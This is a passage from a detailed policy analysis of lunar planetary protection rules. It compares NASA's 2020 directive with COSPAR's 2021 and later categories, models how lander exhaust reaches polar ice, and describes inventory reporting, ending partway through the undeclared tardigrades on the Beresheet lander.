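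NASA's planned lunar missions were aimed at the polar ice, according to the National Academies. A crew landing there would be in Category II-L, so the exemption for the rest of the surface would not apply to the landing that mattered most to NASA. The crew would still no longer have to list its organic materials, which was probably a real convenience, since the Academies expected that to be hard at a long-term base.

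Lindy Elkins-Tanton, who led NASA's Psyche asteroid mission, was more cautious at the launch. She argued that the lunar poles might hold evidence of the steps before life, and that NASA should consider how relaxing protections could affect discoveries in environments that might be irreplaceable. Bridenstine accepted that knowledge was limited, although how far he applied this to the Moon is uncertain. ASU News reports that he said NASA lacked the information to know where it could go on the Moon or Mars. Axios' *NASA changes rules to protect Moon, Mars from contamination* (2020) quotes a very similar remark about Mars alone. The caveat in the lunar directive is better evidence that NASA knew what information it lacked.

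### Acting before the study

The National Academies later observed that NASA had set the boundaries in its lunar directive without first completing the study of lunar categories that the Review Board had recommended and the Academies had backed.

NASA then asked a new standing committee at the Academies for a short report on much the same subject, including which regions of the Moon deserved protection. NASA had already published a map of such regions in July, but the committee, which held three open meetings in September 2020, concluded that a credible answer was "not feasible" until researchers had worked out which investigations surface contamination could spoil. It also found no agreed scientific priorities for exploring the shadowed regions.

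The committee recalled planetary protection's guiding principle of starting conservatively and relaxing a standard only when enough new scientific understanding and consensus support the change. For the Moon, it said, that would mean following COSPAR's existing guidance until the first missions had examined polar ice on site. Pieters gave similar advice, based on the same caveat NASA had used to keep its options open. She argued that if nobody knew how material moved across the Moon, it would be wise to prevent further contamination of the polar deposits until scientists could assess their value.

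Benardini's later account somewhat obscures that the directive came before the Academies' study. His timeline appears under a heading about requirements that evolve with scientific consensus, and it labels Categories I-L and II-L "proposed". But the dates on the same slide put the directive in July 2020 and the study in September and October.

NASA's best reply is that it issued the rule as a temporary one and expected to revise it. Bridenstine stressed that both directives could change. International agreement through COSPAR could take a long time, and NASA planned to use the directives while it sent them to the Academies' committee and then to COSPAR. COSPAR's president, Lennard Fisk, said NASA had kept him informed and that he looked forward to reviewing them. NASA also held a feedback period. The Board and the Academies had both been open to lighter requirements for some landings, and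 NASA had kept the polar caps in a separate category, much as the Board had suggested.

NASA could also argue that it gave up little protection. Its planetary protection officer told the committee that nobody had organised or curated the existing organic inventories for easy use. The committee's modelling suggested that exhaust might leave only very low concentrations of contaminants in the cold traps. The committee also expected most contaminants to stay within a few centimetres of the surface, so deeper samples would be fairly safe. The value of better inventories is still in doubt. In March 2026, the National Academies' *Committee on Planetary Protection Concluding Session* (2026) raised the question of how lists of organics and propellants could help to identify harmful contamination when no one had yet measured the ice directly.

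This is a decent defence of the exemption for most of the Moon, where the paperwork probably protected little and NASA could restore it if studies of exhaust showed otherwise. The defence is much weaker for the poles. A temporary rule could have kept the organic inventory for that 1% of the Moon for another year while the Academies' committee did its work, and missions would have had to fill in only some forms. NASA could reinstate the requirement later, but it would then have to reconstruct the records of any mission that had prepared without it. Dropping the organic inventory at the poles eroded the standard, because NASA had no new evidence that organic contamination there mattered less than it had in 2008.

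The schedule also does little to justify the order of events. The Academies' committee held its meetings within three months of the directive, when the planned landing was still several years away. By January 2026, the goal was to return Americans to the Moon by 2028, according to Benardini and colleagues.

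## COSPAR's 2021 lunar categories and NASA's return to them

When COSPAR revised its policy in June 2021, it still required a full organic inventory for landings at the lunar poles. Missions landing elsewhere on the Moon had to list only the organic products of their engines, and orbiters no longer needed an inventory. NASA adopted these categories that September. COSPAR had set its polar zones at the same latitudes as NASA's July 2020 directive, so each had moved towards the other's position.

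### How COSPAR changes a rule

COSPAR can revise its policy in response to a discovery or a request. The National Academies' *COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy* (2020) describes the steps. Members of COSPAR's commissions for planetary and life sciences seek a consensus with scientific organisations and individual researchers. The Panel on Planetary Protection then drafts the change and submits it to COSPAR's Bureau and Council for approval.

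The panel discusses proposals in open sessions and decides in closed ones. *The COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection* (Coustenis, Kminek and Hedman, 2020), a briefing by the panel's leaders, names SpaceX and Blue Origin as examples of companies welcome at the open sessions. NASA held one of the nine agency seats, and Stern had presented the Review Board's report to the panel in 2019. NASA and industry could therefore both make their case, but NASA still had to persuade the other members.

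The lunar review grew out of advice from the European Space Agency's planetary protection working group and discussions within the panel. The panel thought renewed interest in robotic and human missions justified reviewing the rules, and it began consulting researchers before NASA issued its directive. It recommended new categories on 18 May 2021, and the Bureau approved them on 3 June.

That date weakens one of NASA's better arguments for acting alone. NASA had presented its directive as a stopgap during slower international talks, but COSPAR finished five weeks before the directive was originally due to expire. NASA could have had an agreed rule by waiting less than 11 months.

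### The spring 2020 survey

About 130 people answered the panel's survey. COSPAR received 90 replies directly, and NASA's Lunar Exploration Analysis Group collected the rest through two requests. One went to 25 members of that group and a related advisory group, of whom 8 or 11 replied (the briefing gives both figures). The other went to a mailing list of more than 700 people and drew 31 replies, a response rate below 5%. Those who replied from the mailing list may well have been the people who already cared most about polar ice.

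Coustenis and colleagues give vote counts for the 90 direct replies:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Are volatiles in the permanently shadowed regions of significant interest for studying chemical evolution? | 78 | 12 |
| Are you concerned that contamination from spacecraft could compromise such studies? | 73 | 17 |
| Are you concerned about organic materials breaking down over the long term? | 52 | 38 |
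| Are you concerned about organic volatiles from certain propellants? | 69 | 21 |
| Are you concerned about the release of living or dead biological material? | 61 | 29 |
| Would a list of the organic materials aboard mitigate your concerns? | 66 | 24 |
| Would protected areas with controlled access mitigate your concerns? | 73 | 17 |

The briefing also records up to three abstentions per question, but the yes and no votes already add up to 90, so someone must have counted the abstentions twice.

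The briefing gives only the general direction of the American replies, along with some comments. One respondent thought the quantities involved made contamination an unrealistic concern. Another said a list of materials would help only alongside a model of how they could reach the sampling site. Someone proposed an international agreement to explore only one pole until scientists had studied the volatiles there. A critic of protected areas replied that too many countries and companies with different agendas would be involved.

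The survey is decent evidence that lunar researchers valued the polar ice and worried about rocket exhaust, but not of how much exhaust reaches the ice. Its questions covered only worries and possible remedies, not how burdensome the paperwork was or whether a lander far from the poles could manage with less of it.

COSPAR later listed the consultation among the inputs to its decision that a change was needed. In September 2020, however, the panel's leaders had concluded that the replies were in line with the existing category and requirements. Their suggestion to limit the inventory to volatiles therefore came from the panel's reasoning about which contaminants mattered, and drew little on the replies directly.

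### Categories IIa and IIb

COSPAR kept all lunar missions in Category II and set different duties for three groups:

- **Orbiters and flybys** remain in plain Category II. Their operators provide the usual short documents but no organic inventory.
- **Category IIa** covers landings that will not enter the polar zones or a permanently shadowed region. Operators provide the documents and an inventory limited to organic products that the propulsion system may release.
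- **Category IIb** covers landings that will enter a shadowed region or the polar zones, south of 79°S or north of 86°N. Operators provide the documents and the same full inventory as before, which covers the materials aboard as well as propulsion and life-support products.

In a July press release, COSPAR (2021) called the change a "net relaxation" for almost all of the Moon's surface and pointed out that neither the old rule nor the new one prevented anyone from landing anywhere.

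According to the press release, landings far from the poles still mattered because volatile compounds can migrate through the Moon's extremely thin atmosphere and freeze in the shadowed regions. Unlike the Review Board and NASA, COSPAR acted on this possibility by keeping the requirement to record organic exhaust for these landings, though it dropped the list of solid materials. Dropping that list was mostly a justified correction, since the Academies expected solids to contaminate only the ground near a spacecraft.

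COSPAR had less reason to make two other cuts. Category IIa left out life-support products, although the Academies had ranked them with engine exhaust as a concern and the panel's leaders had suggested keeping them. This made little practical difference at first, since robotic landers have no life support and NASA planned to send its crews to the south pole. COSPAR also dropped the inventory for orbiters and gave no reason in its press release. Both cuts count as erosion, though small.

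COSPAR's polar boundaries are also less well founded than they look. COSPAR cites the Academies' 2020 report for the latitudes in its current policy, but that report only described NASA's boundaries. The latitudes are not based on a calculation of how far contamination spreads.

COSPAR improved on NASA's map by including the shadowed regions as well as the polar zones, so a lander bound for a shadowed crater at 75°S now falls under Category IIb.

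The new policy included no protected areas, although more of the 90 respondents had favoured them than had favoured a list of materials. The panel said it needed ideas from researchers about reserves like those in Antarctica. Four years later, Anand and colleagues were still recommending Antarctic rules as a possible model. The panel's leaders had also asked whether operators should keep used rocket stages from hitting the shadowed regions, or the Moon at all. COSPAR adopted neither restriction in 2021. Reserves and crash restrictions would have limited where operators could go or what they could leave on the Moon, whereas for the inventory COSPAR only asked them to list materials.

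COSPAR's president, Lennard Fisk, described the wider effort to update the policy, which was to cover Mars next, as "relaxing requirements" while keeping exploration consistent with the latest scientific evidence. For the Moon, however, COSPAR relaxed its rules much less than NASA had.

### NASA's September 2021 requirement

On 24 September 2021, NASA issued procedural requirement NPR 8715.24. It replaced the agency's 2017 rules for robotic missions and cancelled the lunar directive, which had lasted just over 14 months.

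NASA's mandatory rules list the Moon under Category II with the note "Cat. IIa & IIb", but do not explain what either class requires. A project manager has to look that up in COSPAR's policy, and the rules are inconsistent about which edition to use. The main text refers to the policy as amended in August 2020, before the lunar classes existed, while the reference list gives the June 2021 version. NASA must have meant the later one, since it uses the new class names.

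NASA corrected the directive's more serious flaw by widening its definition of forward contamination to cover organic materials and volatiles, including rocket exhaust, as well as organisms.

NASA also moved the job of assigning categories from the planetary protection officer, who held it under the 2017 rules, to the mission directorate running the project. The officer must still agree to the category. Seasly (2022), in *NASA's Revised Planetary Protection Policy and Implementation*, presents this as merging planetary protection into ordinary project management. The change also gives the initiative to the part of NASA that wants the mission to fly. Because the officer can withhold agreement, this matters less than it might have before the Office moved to the safety organisation.

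A commitment to balance "scientific discovery, space exploration, commercial activities, and safety" shows the Review Board's influence. NASA also kept its condition for supporting outside missions, though operators only have to make "reasonable efforts" to meet it.

The largest gap is that the new requirement covers robotic missions, including those launched from crewed spacecraft, but not the crewed missions themselves. The lunar directive had covered both. Cancelling it fixed the rules for robotic landers but left NASA without a procedural requirement for crewed lunar missions. In July 2022, Seasly said NASA planned to write one for crewed missions to the Moon and Mars. It was not among the current documents that Benardini and colleagues listed in January 2026.

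The Office of Planetary Protection was already handling crewed missions without a formal rule for them. The same update mentions a pre-launch report for Artemis II and planning for Artemis III's category and reports. A formal rule would still be useful, because crewed missions carry far more organic material than the robotic missions that formal rules already cover.

### The three rules compared

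The table compares the 2008 rule, NASA's directive and the 2021 rule. The first and last columns follow COSPAR's text, which applies to missions with or without a crew.

| Duty | 2008 rule | July 2020 directive | 2021 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and mission reports | All missions | Missions to the poles and historic sites | All missions |
| List of organic materials aboard, above 1 kg | All missions | None | Category IIb landings |
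| Organic products released by propulsion | All missions | None | All landings |
| Organic products released by life support | All missions | None | Category IIb landings |
| Separate inventory of biological material | None | Missions to the poles and historic sites | None |
| Separate record of crew waste | None | Crewed missions to the poles and historic sites | None |

An orbiter's operator needed the documents and a full organic inventory under the 2008 rule. NASA based its directive's categories on places, so an orbiter's duties presumably depended on where it might come down. Since 2021 the operator has needed only the documents. This lighter requirement is sensible unless the orbiter crashes near a pole. In that case, the end-of-mission report should give the location, but there may be no list of what the spacecraft contained. COSPAR's general advice on reporting asks for an inventory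 of spacecraft that hit another world, but only where the specific rules require one, and the lunar rules exempt orbiters.

Suppose a company's commercial lander carries NASA instruments to 40°N on the Moon under a contract that applies NASA's rules. In 2019 the company would have needed the documents and a full inventory. In late 2020 it would have needed neither. Since September 2021 it has needed the documents and a list of organic exhaust products. That list could be very short because NASA does not count carbon monoxide or carbon dioxide as organic, and the water and nitrogen in exhaust contain no carbon. Without NASA's involvement, the company would have had no duties to NASA under any of the three rules.

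For a crewed lander at the south pole, COSPAR's 2008 rule called for a full inventory, including life-support products, but NASA's rules at the time covered only robotic missions. Under the directive, NASA would have had to account for the crew's waste and list biological material, but not plastics or exhaust. COSPAR's 2021 rule brings back the full organic inventory. Food, packaging and bodily waste are organic, so they would seem to belong on the list if there is more than 1 kg of them. COSPAR made no exception for crews, despite the Academies' doubts about keeping such an inventory at a long-term base.

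A CubeSat orbiting the Moon needed an inventory under the 2008 rule, and the directive would have treated it like any other orbiter. Since 2021 it has needed no inventory, so the stricter threshold NASA used for Artemis I no longer matters for such missions. A CubeSat carried to the surface on a polar lander is different because its materials end up beside the ice. COSPAR's 2021 text did not mention payloads carried this way, but NASA told project managers to consult the planetary protection officer about secondary payloads as early as possible.

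The 2021 rule added no requirements to those of 2008. Orbiters no longer needed an inventory, and landers outside the polar zones and shadowed regions no longer had to list the materials aboard or the products of life support. The other 2008 requirements stayed in place.

NASA's return to COSPAR's categories restored far more requirements than it removed. Missions to the 99% of the surface that NASA had exempted needed documents again, every lander needed some record of its exhaust, and polar landers needed the full organic inventory. The directive had introduced the only new duties in the whole sequence of rule changes, a separate inventory of biological material and a record of crew waste, and both ended with it. NASA may still collect some of this information, since Seasly listed updates to biological inventories among the end-of-mission items in a planned technical standard.

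The historic sites also lost their special status. A lander that lands beside the Apollo 11 site now falls into Category IIa, like any other equatorial landing. This was a loss if the biological material the crews left is worth studying, but COSPAR's lunar rule concerns chemical evolution and was never designed to protect that material.

### The 2024 and 2026 texts

COSPAR (2024) rewrote the policy for clarity and stated that the technical content had not changed, which was largely true for the Moon. The new edition confirmed that Category IIb applies to every permanently shadowed region, whatever its latitude. Its definition of Category II also named organic material as a possible contaminant.

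COSPAR softened the policy's wording, replacing "requirements" with "guidelines" and most uses of "shall" with "should". It now described the policy as voluntary and not legally binding. These changes did not alter the policy's legal force, because the panel's leaders had already called it non-binding in 2020.

The changes to reporting were more important. The 2021 policy called for COSPAR's members to report to COSPAR, which would publish the reports and send an annual record to the UN Secretary-General. The 2024 edition recommends that operators first give the authority authorising the mission a reasoned argument that they have met the policy's objectives. It still recommends sharing information with the panel within six months of launch and within a year of the mission's end, and it keeps an open repository, but its reporting chapter no longer mentions the United Nations. COSPAR said it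 wanted to avoid looking like a regulator or raising concerns about holding confidential information. That is understandable for a voluntary scientific body, but the lunar rule only requires operators to provide information, and an inventory is of little use to future scientists if it stays in a company's files.

The rewrite also introduced some confusion about exhaust. A summary table listed an organic inventory for "IIb only", although the text still required a limited one for IIa. The IIb text had previously referred readers to a passage covering both materials and engine products. The rewrite referred them instead to the reporting chapter and moved the sentence about engine products to a glossary entry for "organic archive". An operator following the new reference would find the 1 kg threshold but could easily miss the exhaust requirement. These were probably drafting errors, but as late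 as December 2025, one slide in a briefing by COSPAR (2025) still described the inventory as only for polar and shadowed landings, while another gave the correct IIa rule.

The 2026 edition, which COSPAR's Bureau approved in November 2025, fixed the table and made the lunar rule stricter. COSPAR presented new guidelines for icy worlds as the substantive change and described the rest as editorial. Yet the IIa inventory now covers volatile organic material, leftover propellant and combustion products from propulsion, attitude control "and other spacecraft systems". That wording seems to bring back life-support vents and to include inorganic exhaust gases, which the older inventories omitted. An equatorial lander that had a very short inventory under the 2021 rule may now have to describe most of what its engines release.

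For Category IIb, the inventory must now include subsidiary payloads, even those that would reach the surface only if something plausible went wrong. This makes clear that a CubeSat aboard a polar lander must be listed. A new table explicitly places crewed lunar missions in Categories II, IIa and IIb. The IIb paragraph does not mention exhaust separately, but COSPAR presumably still expects missions to report it, since otherwise a polar lander would report less about its exhaust than an equatorial one.

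These changes restored part of what COSPAR had cut in 2021 and brought the inventory closer to covering the contaminants that worried researchers. NASA's requirement still dated from 2021 and was due to expire on 24 September 2026. That same month, NASA ordered a revision of its rules for every celestial body it explores.

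## How a landing contaminates polar ice, and what an inventory can do about it

Wherever a lander touches down on the Moon, some of its exhaust will probably reach the polar cold traps. One small lander sends far too little to spoil a sample of buried ice. Repeated landings by very large vehicles are more worrying because they could roughly double the natural amount of water in the shadowed craters' surface frost. An inventory may help later scientists recognise this material, but it does not prevent the contamination.

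### From the engine to a cold trap

When a lander descends from low lunar orbit, most of its exhaust escapes to space. The National Academies assumed in 2020 that about a quarter could reach the surface. The exhaust's composition depends on the fuel. By their calculations, a methane-oxygen engine emits 46% carbon dioxide and 45% water by mass. Smaller landers mostly use hypergols, propellants that ignite on contact with each other, and a typical pair produces 42% nitrogen, 30% carbon dioxide, 21% water and about 0.06% methane. A hydrogen-oxygen engine emits about 97% water and no carbon.

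The Moon's atmosphere is so thin that gas molecules rarely collide once they leave the plume. Each follows a ballistic arc, lands, and may stick for a while before heat or sunlight releases it for another hop. *Temporary atmospheres produced by human activities on the Moon* (Killen, Sprague and Farrell, 2024) uses formulas for a molecule leaving at 45° and its most probable speed. These give a hop length of 2kT/mg, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature, m the molecule's mass and g lunar gravity. Warm, light molecules therefore travel furthest. A water molecule covers about 110 km in six minutes at 200 K (−73 °C), and 228 km in about nine minutes at 400 K.

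The hopping ends in one of three ways. A molecule moving faster than about 2.4 km/s escapes the Moon altogether. Shipley, Metzger and Lane (2023), in *Lunar Cold Trap Contamination by Landing Vehicles*, calculated how often that happens:

| Gas | Share escaping at 380 K (daytime surface) | Share escaping at 1,800 K |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 31% | 86% |
| Water | 0.00004% | 7.7% |
| Nitrogen or carbon monoxide | Almost none | 1.4% |
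| Carbon dioxide | None | 0.08% |

Except for hydrogen, most of the gas that reaches the surface stays on the Moon. Hot gas can travel far even if it does not escape. At 1,800 K, half of the water lands within about 400 km of its source on the first hop, but some lands almost on the opposite side of the Moon.

Ultraviolet light from the Sun breaks apart much of the rest. Molecules that land on the night side can freeze there until morning. Permanently shadowed regions get no direct sunlight, so a molecule that lands on cold enough ground there stays. Most simple organic compounds evaporate more easily than water, so they need colder ground to stay frozen, and such ground probably covers a smaller area.

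The biggest uncertainty is how strongly each molecule sticks to lunar soil. Killen and colleagues write that no one has studied this systematically for any molecule except water.

### What the simulations found

Parvathy Prem, a planetary scientist at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, led a simulation of the water vapour from a 1,200 kg lander touching down near the Moon's south pole. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *Simulations Show Lander Exhaust Could Cloud Studies of Lunar Ices* (2020), the vapour spread around the whole Moon in a few hours. After two months 30–40% of it remained, and roughly 20% would eventually freeze out near the poles. The simulation covered only water vapour, which makes up about a third of a typical lander's exhaust, and some of the other gases may last longer. The paper appeared on 11 August 2020, a month after NASA exempted missions to most of the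 Moon from any reporting duty.

There is some direct evidence that exhaust lingers. In *Understanding the Impact of Exploration on the Lunar Volatile System*, a presentation to the Academies' committee, Prem (2026) showed measurements of Apollo 12 exhaust gases taken both 14 hours and 58 days after the landing.

Francisca Paiva and Silvio Sinibaldi extended the modelling to methane, using the European Space Agency's planned Argonaut lander as their example. Their model included collisions between molecules, ultraviolet light and the solar wind. AGU, the society that published their study, reports in its press release *Lunar spacecraft exhaust could obscure clues to origins of life* (2026) that methane from a south pole landing reaches the north pole in the model in under two lunar days, or about two months. After seven lunar days, 42% has frozen at the south pole and 12% at the north. Paiva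 concluded that "wherever you land, you will have contamination everywhere".

These shares may amount to very little methane. In the Academies' example, a 1-tonne hypergolic lander releases about 160 kg of exhaust near the surface, including about 100 g of methane. If 54% of that methane froze at the poles, the deposit would be about 53 g, spread over thousands of square kilometres. If Argonaut released ten times as much, the deposit would still be only about half a kilogram. Leftover fuel that a lander vents without burning would add to this, and could easily exceed it. The shares are also uncertain, because researchers know little about how methane sticks to lunar soil.

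### A worked example

Take the larger of the National Academies' two examples, a methane-oxygen lander with a mass of 100 tonnes at touchdown.

1. **Exhaust.** Descending from low orbit takes a change in speed of about 1.7 km/s, and the last quarter of that, 425 m/s, supplies the exhaust that may reach the surface. The rocket equation gives the propellant as the landed mass × (e^(Δv/(I × g₀)) − 1). With Δv = 425 m/s, an engine efficiency (specific impulse, I) of 360 seconds and Earth gravity (g₀) of 9.81 m/s², the answer is about 12,800 kg.
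2. **Water.** At 45% of the exhaust, this is about 5,800 kg.
3. **Deposit.** If every kilogram froze evenly across the Moon's 17,000 km² of shadowed ground, each square metre would receive about 0.34 milligrams.
4. **Sample.** A scoop of the top 5 mm of soil, at a density of 1,500 kg/m³, collects 7.5 kg from each square metre. The exhaust water makes up about 0.0000045% of its weight.

LCROSS found 5.6% water in the debris from Cabeus, over a million times as much. The third step also overstates the total, because in Prem's simulation only about a fifth of the water reached the cold traps. But a crater close to the landing site would get more than its share, and the Academies did not model a landing inside a shadowed region.

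The result depends heavily on how deep the scoop goes, because the exhaust lies on top and a thinner sample contains less native material to dilute it. In the top half-micrometre, the same 0.34 milligrams would be about 0.045% of the soil by weight. Ultraviolet observations from lunar orbit suggest that the top few hundred nanometres naturally contain 0.3–2% ice. If all the exhaust water arrived, an instrument that reads only that layer could therefore measure 2–15% more water than before the landing.

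### Surface frost and buried ice

Heavy landers could do real damage to that thin layer. *Possible Anthropogenic Contributions to the LAMP-observed Surficial Icy Regolith* (2024), a study led by William Farrell of the Space Science Institute, puts the natural surface water in the larger southern shadowed craters at between 2 and 60 tonnes. The six Apollo landings, all far from the poles, could have added at most 0.36 tonnes. A single landing by Starship, SpaceX's very large vehicle, could in some cases add more than 10 tonnes. That is more than all the water in the worked example, so the study's figure must be based on a larger release. One such landing would add more than five times the natural total if that total is near 2 tonnes, and about six could match it if it is near 60.

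Distance would do little to protect the craters closest to a base. *Possible Magnetic Perturbations Associated with Starship Lunar Landings* (Farrell, Boccelli and Tucker, 2026) maps where water could go after evaporating from a deposit left by a Starship at 89°S. The water can reach the floors of Shackleton, Shoemaker and Haworth craters in one hop.

Prem has also estimated that future landings might together leave 36–148 tonnes of water in shadowed regions near the south pole, compared with about 60 tonnes of natural surface frost. The range depends on guesses about how many landers will fly, what they will release and how much of it will migrate.

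The surface frost, though, is probably young. *The young age of the LAMP-observed frost* (Farrell, Hurley and colleagues, 2019) estimates that impacts and charged particles remove the top 500 nanometres in less than 2,000 years. Researchers could use this frost to learn how water reaches the poles today, but they don't expect it to hold a record from billions of years ago.

The older record probably lies deeper. The National Academies reported estimates of 1–2% ice by weight in the top metre and perhaps 30–50% at around 10 metres, although nobody has confirmed the thick deposits. Water from the solar wind would collect at the surface, while water from large impacts or ancient volcanoes would lie in buried patches or layers. Small impacts take about 80,000 years to turn over the top few centimetres, and molecules diffuse downwards about as slowly. Exhaust from this century's landings will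 therefore stay near the surface unless someone drills or digs through it.

This led the Academies to conclude that exhaust from distant landers poses little threat to many studies of the shadowed regions. They thought a dirty drill could be a greater risk to a buried sample than all the earlier landings. The Apollo samples offer mild support, since the amino acids in them showed no relationship to how far the soil was from the Apollo 17 lander when astronauts collected it. But that soil came from warm, sunlit ground, and shadowed ground may behave differently.

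The Academies' six findings were more cautious than this conclusion might suggest. The Academies found that the poles had significant scientific potential, including for prebiotic chemistry, but that nobody yet understood how the cold traps worked or what was in them. They wanted measurements on the ground before large-scale human exploration and mining began.

### Why microbes matter less

The Academies dismissed NASA's biological inventory mainly because nothing from Earth can grow on the Moon. They also cited a model of how ultraviolet light, vacuum, heat and radiation kill microbes on spacecraft. The model estimated that the outer surfaces of every lander on the Moon were free of living microbes by 2019, and that by 2030 the deep interiors of all but one would hold at most ten living cells. The exception, a Chinese Chang'e lander with its Yutu rover, could still hold about 129,000.

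A shadowed crater has no direct sunlight and very little heat, so microbes there could last much longer. The Academies left open whether some might stay viable for tens of millions of years, though none would multiply. The Academies wanted operators to report only biological payloads carried on purpose, because the model did not cover those.

### Latitude is a poor boundary for gas

COSPAR's polar zones begin at 79°S and 86°N. Boundaries like these make sense for solid materials, because a plastic panel contaminates only the ground around it, but they are nearly arbitrary for gas. The northern boundary is only about 120 km from the pole, roughly one hop for a water molecule at 200 K. Exhaust from a lander at 85°N, just outside the zone, could reach the pole almost immediately.

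The National Academies noted in 2020 that COSPAR's guidelines treated exhaust and solids alike. The 2021 rule largely fixed this, and the zones now mainly determine which missions must list solid materials.

Prem also found it "not entirely clear" why the northern and southern lines were drawn at different latitudes, and pointed out that not every shadowed region is cold enough to trap volatiles. Prem added that the direction a lander's engines point affects which craters the exhaust reaches, so two landers at the same site could contaminate different ground.

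### What a record can and cannot do

An inventory works best for distinctive compounds such as synthetic lubricants. Water, carbon dioxide, ammonia and methane are harder to trace because the ice already contains them.

Isotopes can help, but only up to a point. Suppose a fraction f of the water in a sample came from exhaust. The ratio of heavy to ordinary hydrogen in the sample is then approximately:

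measured ratio = f × exhaust ratio + (1 − f) × native ratio

An operator can measure the propellant's isotopes before launch, and a good record would include the result. That still leaves one equation with two unknowns, f and the native ratio. The native ratio could show where Earth's water came from. A deeper sample might supply it, but only if the deep and surface ice have the same origin, and nobody knows whether they do. Researchers could estimate f separately by tracing other exhaust gases or by fitting landers with witness plates, which are clean surfaces that collect whatever settles on them.

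Without such measurements, subtraction can give very imprecise answers. If an orbiter measured 150 tonnes of surface frost near the south pole after the landings in Prem's estimate, subtracting 36–148 tonnes of exhaust water would leave anywhere from 2 to 114 tonnes of natural frost. Complete records would narrow the range by showing how many landers came and what they released, but they wouldn't show how much of it reached the craters.

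An inventory limited to organic products also leaves out most of what matters for polar ice. By the Academies' figures, the 12,800 kg of exhaust in the worked example contains only about an eighth of a gram of organic compounds, if the fuel burns as completely as they assumed. The inventory would omit the 5,800 kg of water. A hydrogen-oxygen lander would deposit even more water, yet it would have no organic exhaust to declare. COSPAR's 2026 wording is an improvement because it seems to cover inorganic exhaust too.

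NASA does not expect the reports to be very precise. Benardini, Lalime and Spry (2026), in *Office of Planetary Protection Update*, describe them as a first step that future scientists can use for context. They would give rough quantities and a simple account of what is in the tanks. Prem wants more detail for modelling exhaust, including landing trajectories and the composition and flow rate of the gas.

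### Is a record enough?

The case for relying on records is fairly good for buried ice, because clean drilling equipment would do more to protect a deep sample than limits on landers. A protected area would not keep exhaust out, since gas from a landing hundreds of kilometres away could still drift in. A numerical limit is also hard to set, because the amount of contamination that spoils a study depends on the question and the instrument, and both change. Scientists were still opening untouched Apollo samples 50 years after the missions. Prem suggests shifting the aim from preventing environmental impact towards understanding and adapting to it.

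But records cannot restore a contaminated surface. The argument from buried ice does not cover surface frost, and it weakens once people start to dig. The European Science Foundation's *New ESF Study for ESA Identifies Measures* describes a review that goes beyond documentation and recommends assessing missions' environmental impact, monitoring contamination, and ranking sites by priority, with restrictions on when missions may visit them, to avoid a "gold rush".

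Although gas spreads, a protected area could still work by excluding direct landings, drilling and crewed bases, because their effects are strongest nearby. Boccelli, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Venting and Outgassing Simulations of Pressurized Lunar Modules*, modelled the air vented from a crewed module's airlock and the gas given off by its insulation and solar panels. They estimate that scientists may have to go 3 km or more from the module to measure a polar crater's natural water. This figure is preliminary because they simplified the module's design and temperatures. Spacesuits also release water, which they evaporate to cool astronauts. At the rate Killen and colleagues give, two astronauts would release about 8 kg during an eight-hour walk.

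Designers can reduce some of these releases. Pumps could recover about 90% of the air in an airlock, and Boccelli and colleagues found that upward-facing vents put less gas on the ground than forward-facing ones. Paiva thinks colder landing sites might hold more of the exhaust near the lander. None of these measures requires closing any part of the Moon, but an inventory gives operators little reason to adopt them, since a lander complies however much gas it vents.

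The strongest case is for controlling the order of missions. A small lander could sample the surface of a few craters before heavy vehicles start landing nearby, which would give researchers a baseline for later measurements. The Academies thought the first clean samples would be especially valuable, and Dana Hurley, one of Prem's co-authors, has called for studying the deposits while they are relatively pristine. Researchers would first have to agree on which craters to sample.

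## Reporting and compliance on actual lunar missions

Complying with the lunar rules mostly means filling in forms with information that a mission's engineers already have. NASA can check the answers, but there is no public sign that it has audited a lunar inventory or that anyone has been penalized for an omission. Most of the scientists NASA consulted in 2024 did not know the inventories existed. By March 2026, NASA's own planetary protection officials were questioning the value of collecting them.

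### One report, from materials list to archive

Suppose a company is sending a lander to 85°S with NASA instruments aboard, under a contract that applies NASA's rules. This is a Category IIb mission, so the company has to list the lander's organic materials and account for the gases it releases.

Compiling the inventory starts with the materials identification and usage list, which spacecraft engineers keep anyway. Someone copies the organic entries from it onto NASA's inventory form. On the 2019 version, which the National Academies reprinted, a mission gave the mass in kilograms for any material above 1 kg, marked anything between 100 g and 1 kg as a "small amount", and marked anything lighter as "traces". If a lander carries 12 kg of silicone adhesive, 400 g of lubricant and 30 g of ink, the form lists a mass only for the adhesive. These categories are coarse, since 20 entries marked "small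 amount" could total anywhere from 2 to 20 kg. But missions using the form still recorded materials below the rule's 1 kg threshold.

In its August 2022 technical standard, NASA told lunar landing missions to report leftover propellant and combustion products as well as organic volatiles, which COSPAR did not do until its 2026 edition.

The same standard is also weaker than COSPAR's rule because it leaves out the permanently shadowed craters nearer the equator, which COSPAR had added to Category IIb the year before. To assign categories, NASA defined permanently shadowed regions and the lunar poles together as everything south of 79°S or north of 86°N.

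The company puts its figures in a pre-launch report, which needs the planetary protection officer's agreement. At the end of the mission, it reports where all the launched hardware ended up and which volatiles are still aboard or have escaped. Benardini and colleagues describe the pre-launch figures as an estimate and the final ones as an update based on a model and the disposal plan, so neither depends on measuring gas on the Moon. If the company expected to have 20 kg of fuel left and the lander touched down with 35 kg, the final report should account for all 35 kg, including any that the operators vented.

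NASA archives the reports and notes which parts it cannot freely release because they contain proprietary information or fall under US arms-export rules. COSPAR's panel could help countries coordinate their reports if necessary. Even so, a chemist outside the United States might know that a record exists but not be allowed to read it.

The rough quantities NASA accepts are precise enough to trace a lubricant, but not to work out how much of a crater's frost came from exhaust.

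### The tardigrades on Beresheet

The best-known breach of lunar reporting rules involved a payload that would almost certainly have been allowed. SpaceIL, an Israeli nonprofit, launched its Beresheet lander on a SpaceX rocket on 22 February 2019, and the lander crashed in the Moon's Sea of Serenity on 11 April. Beresheet carried a disc-sized archive from the Arch Mission Foundation, a nonprofit that sends cultural records and DNA into space as a backup of humanity. According to The Times of Israel's *Occupation force*, the archive held millions of pages of data, DNA samples and thousands of dehydrated tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive in a vacuum.

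The foundation had declared the archive but not the biological samples. Its co-founder, Nova Spivack, had planned to send the samples on later flights, according to TechSpot's *Failed Israeli lunar lander Beresheet had a secret biological payload*. A few weeks before he was due to deliver the archive, he and an engineer decided to add them to this flight. They reportedly put the tardigrades in epoxy and in the Kapton tape that sealed the archive. "We didn't tell them we were putting life in this thing," Spivack later told Mashable, explaining that space agencies dislike last-minute changes.

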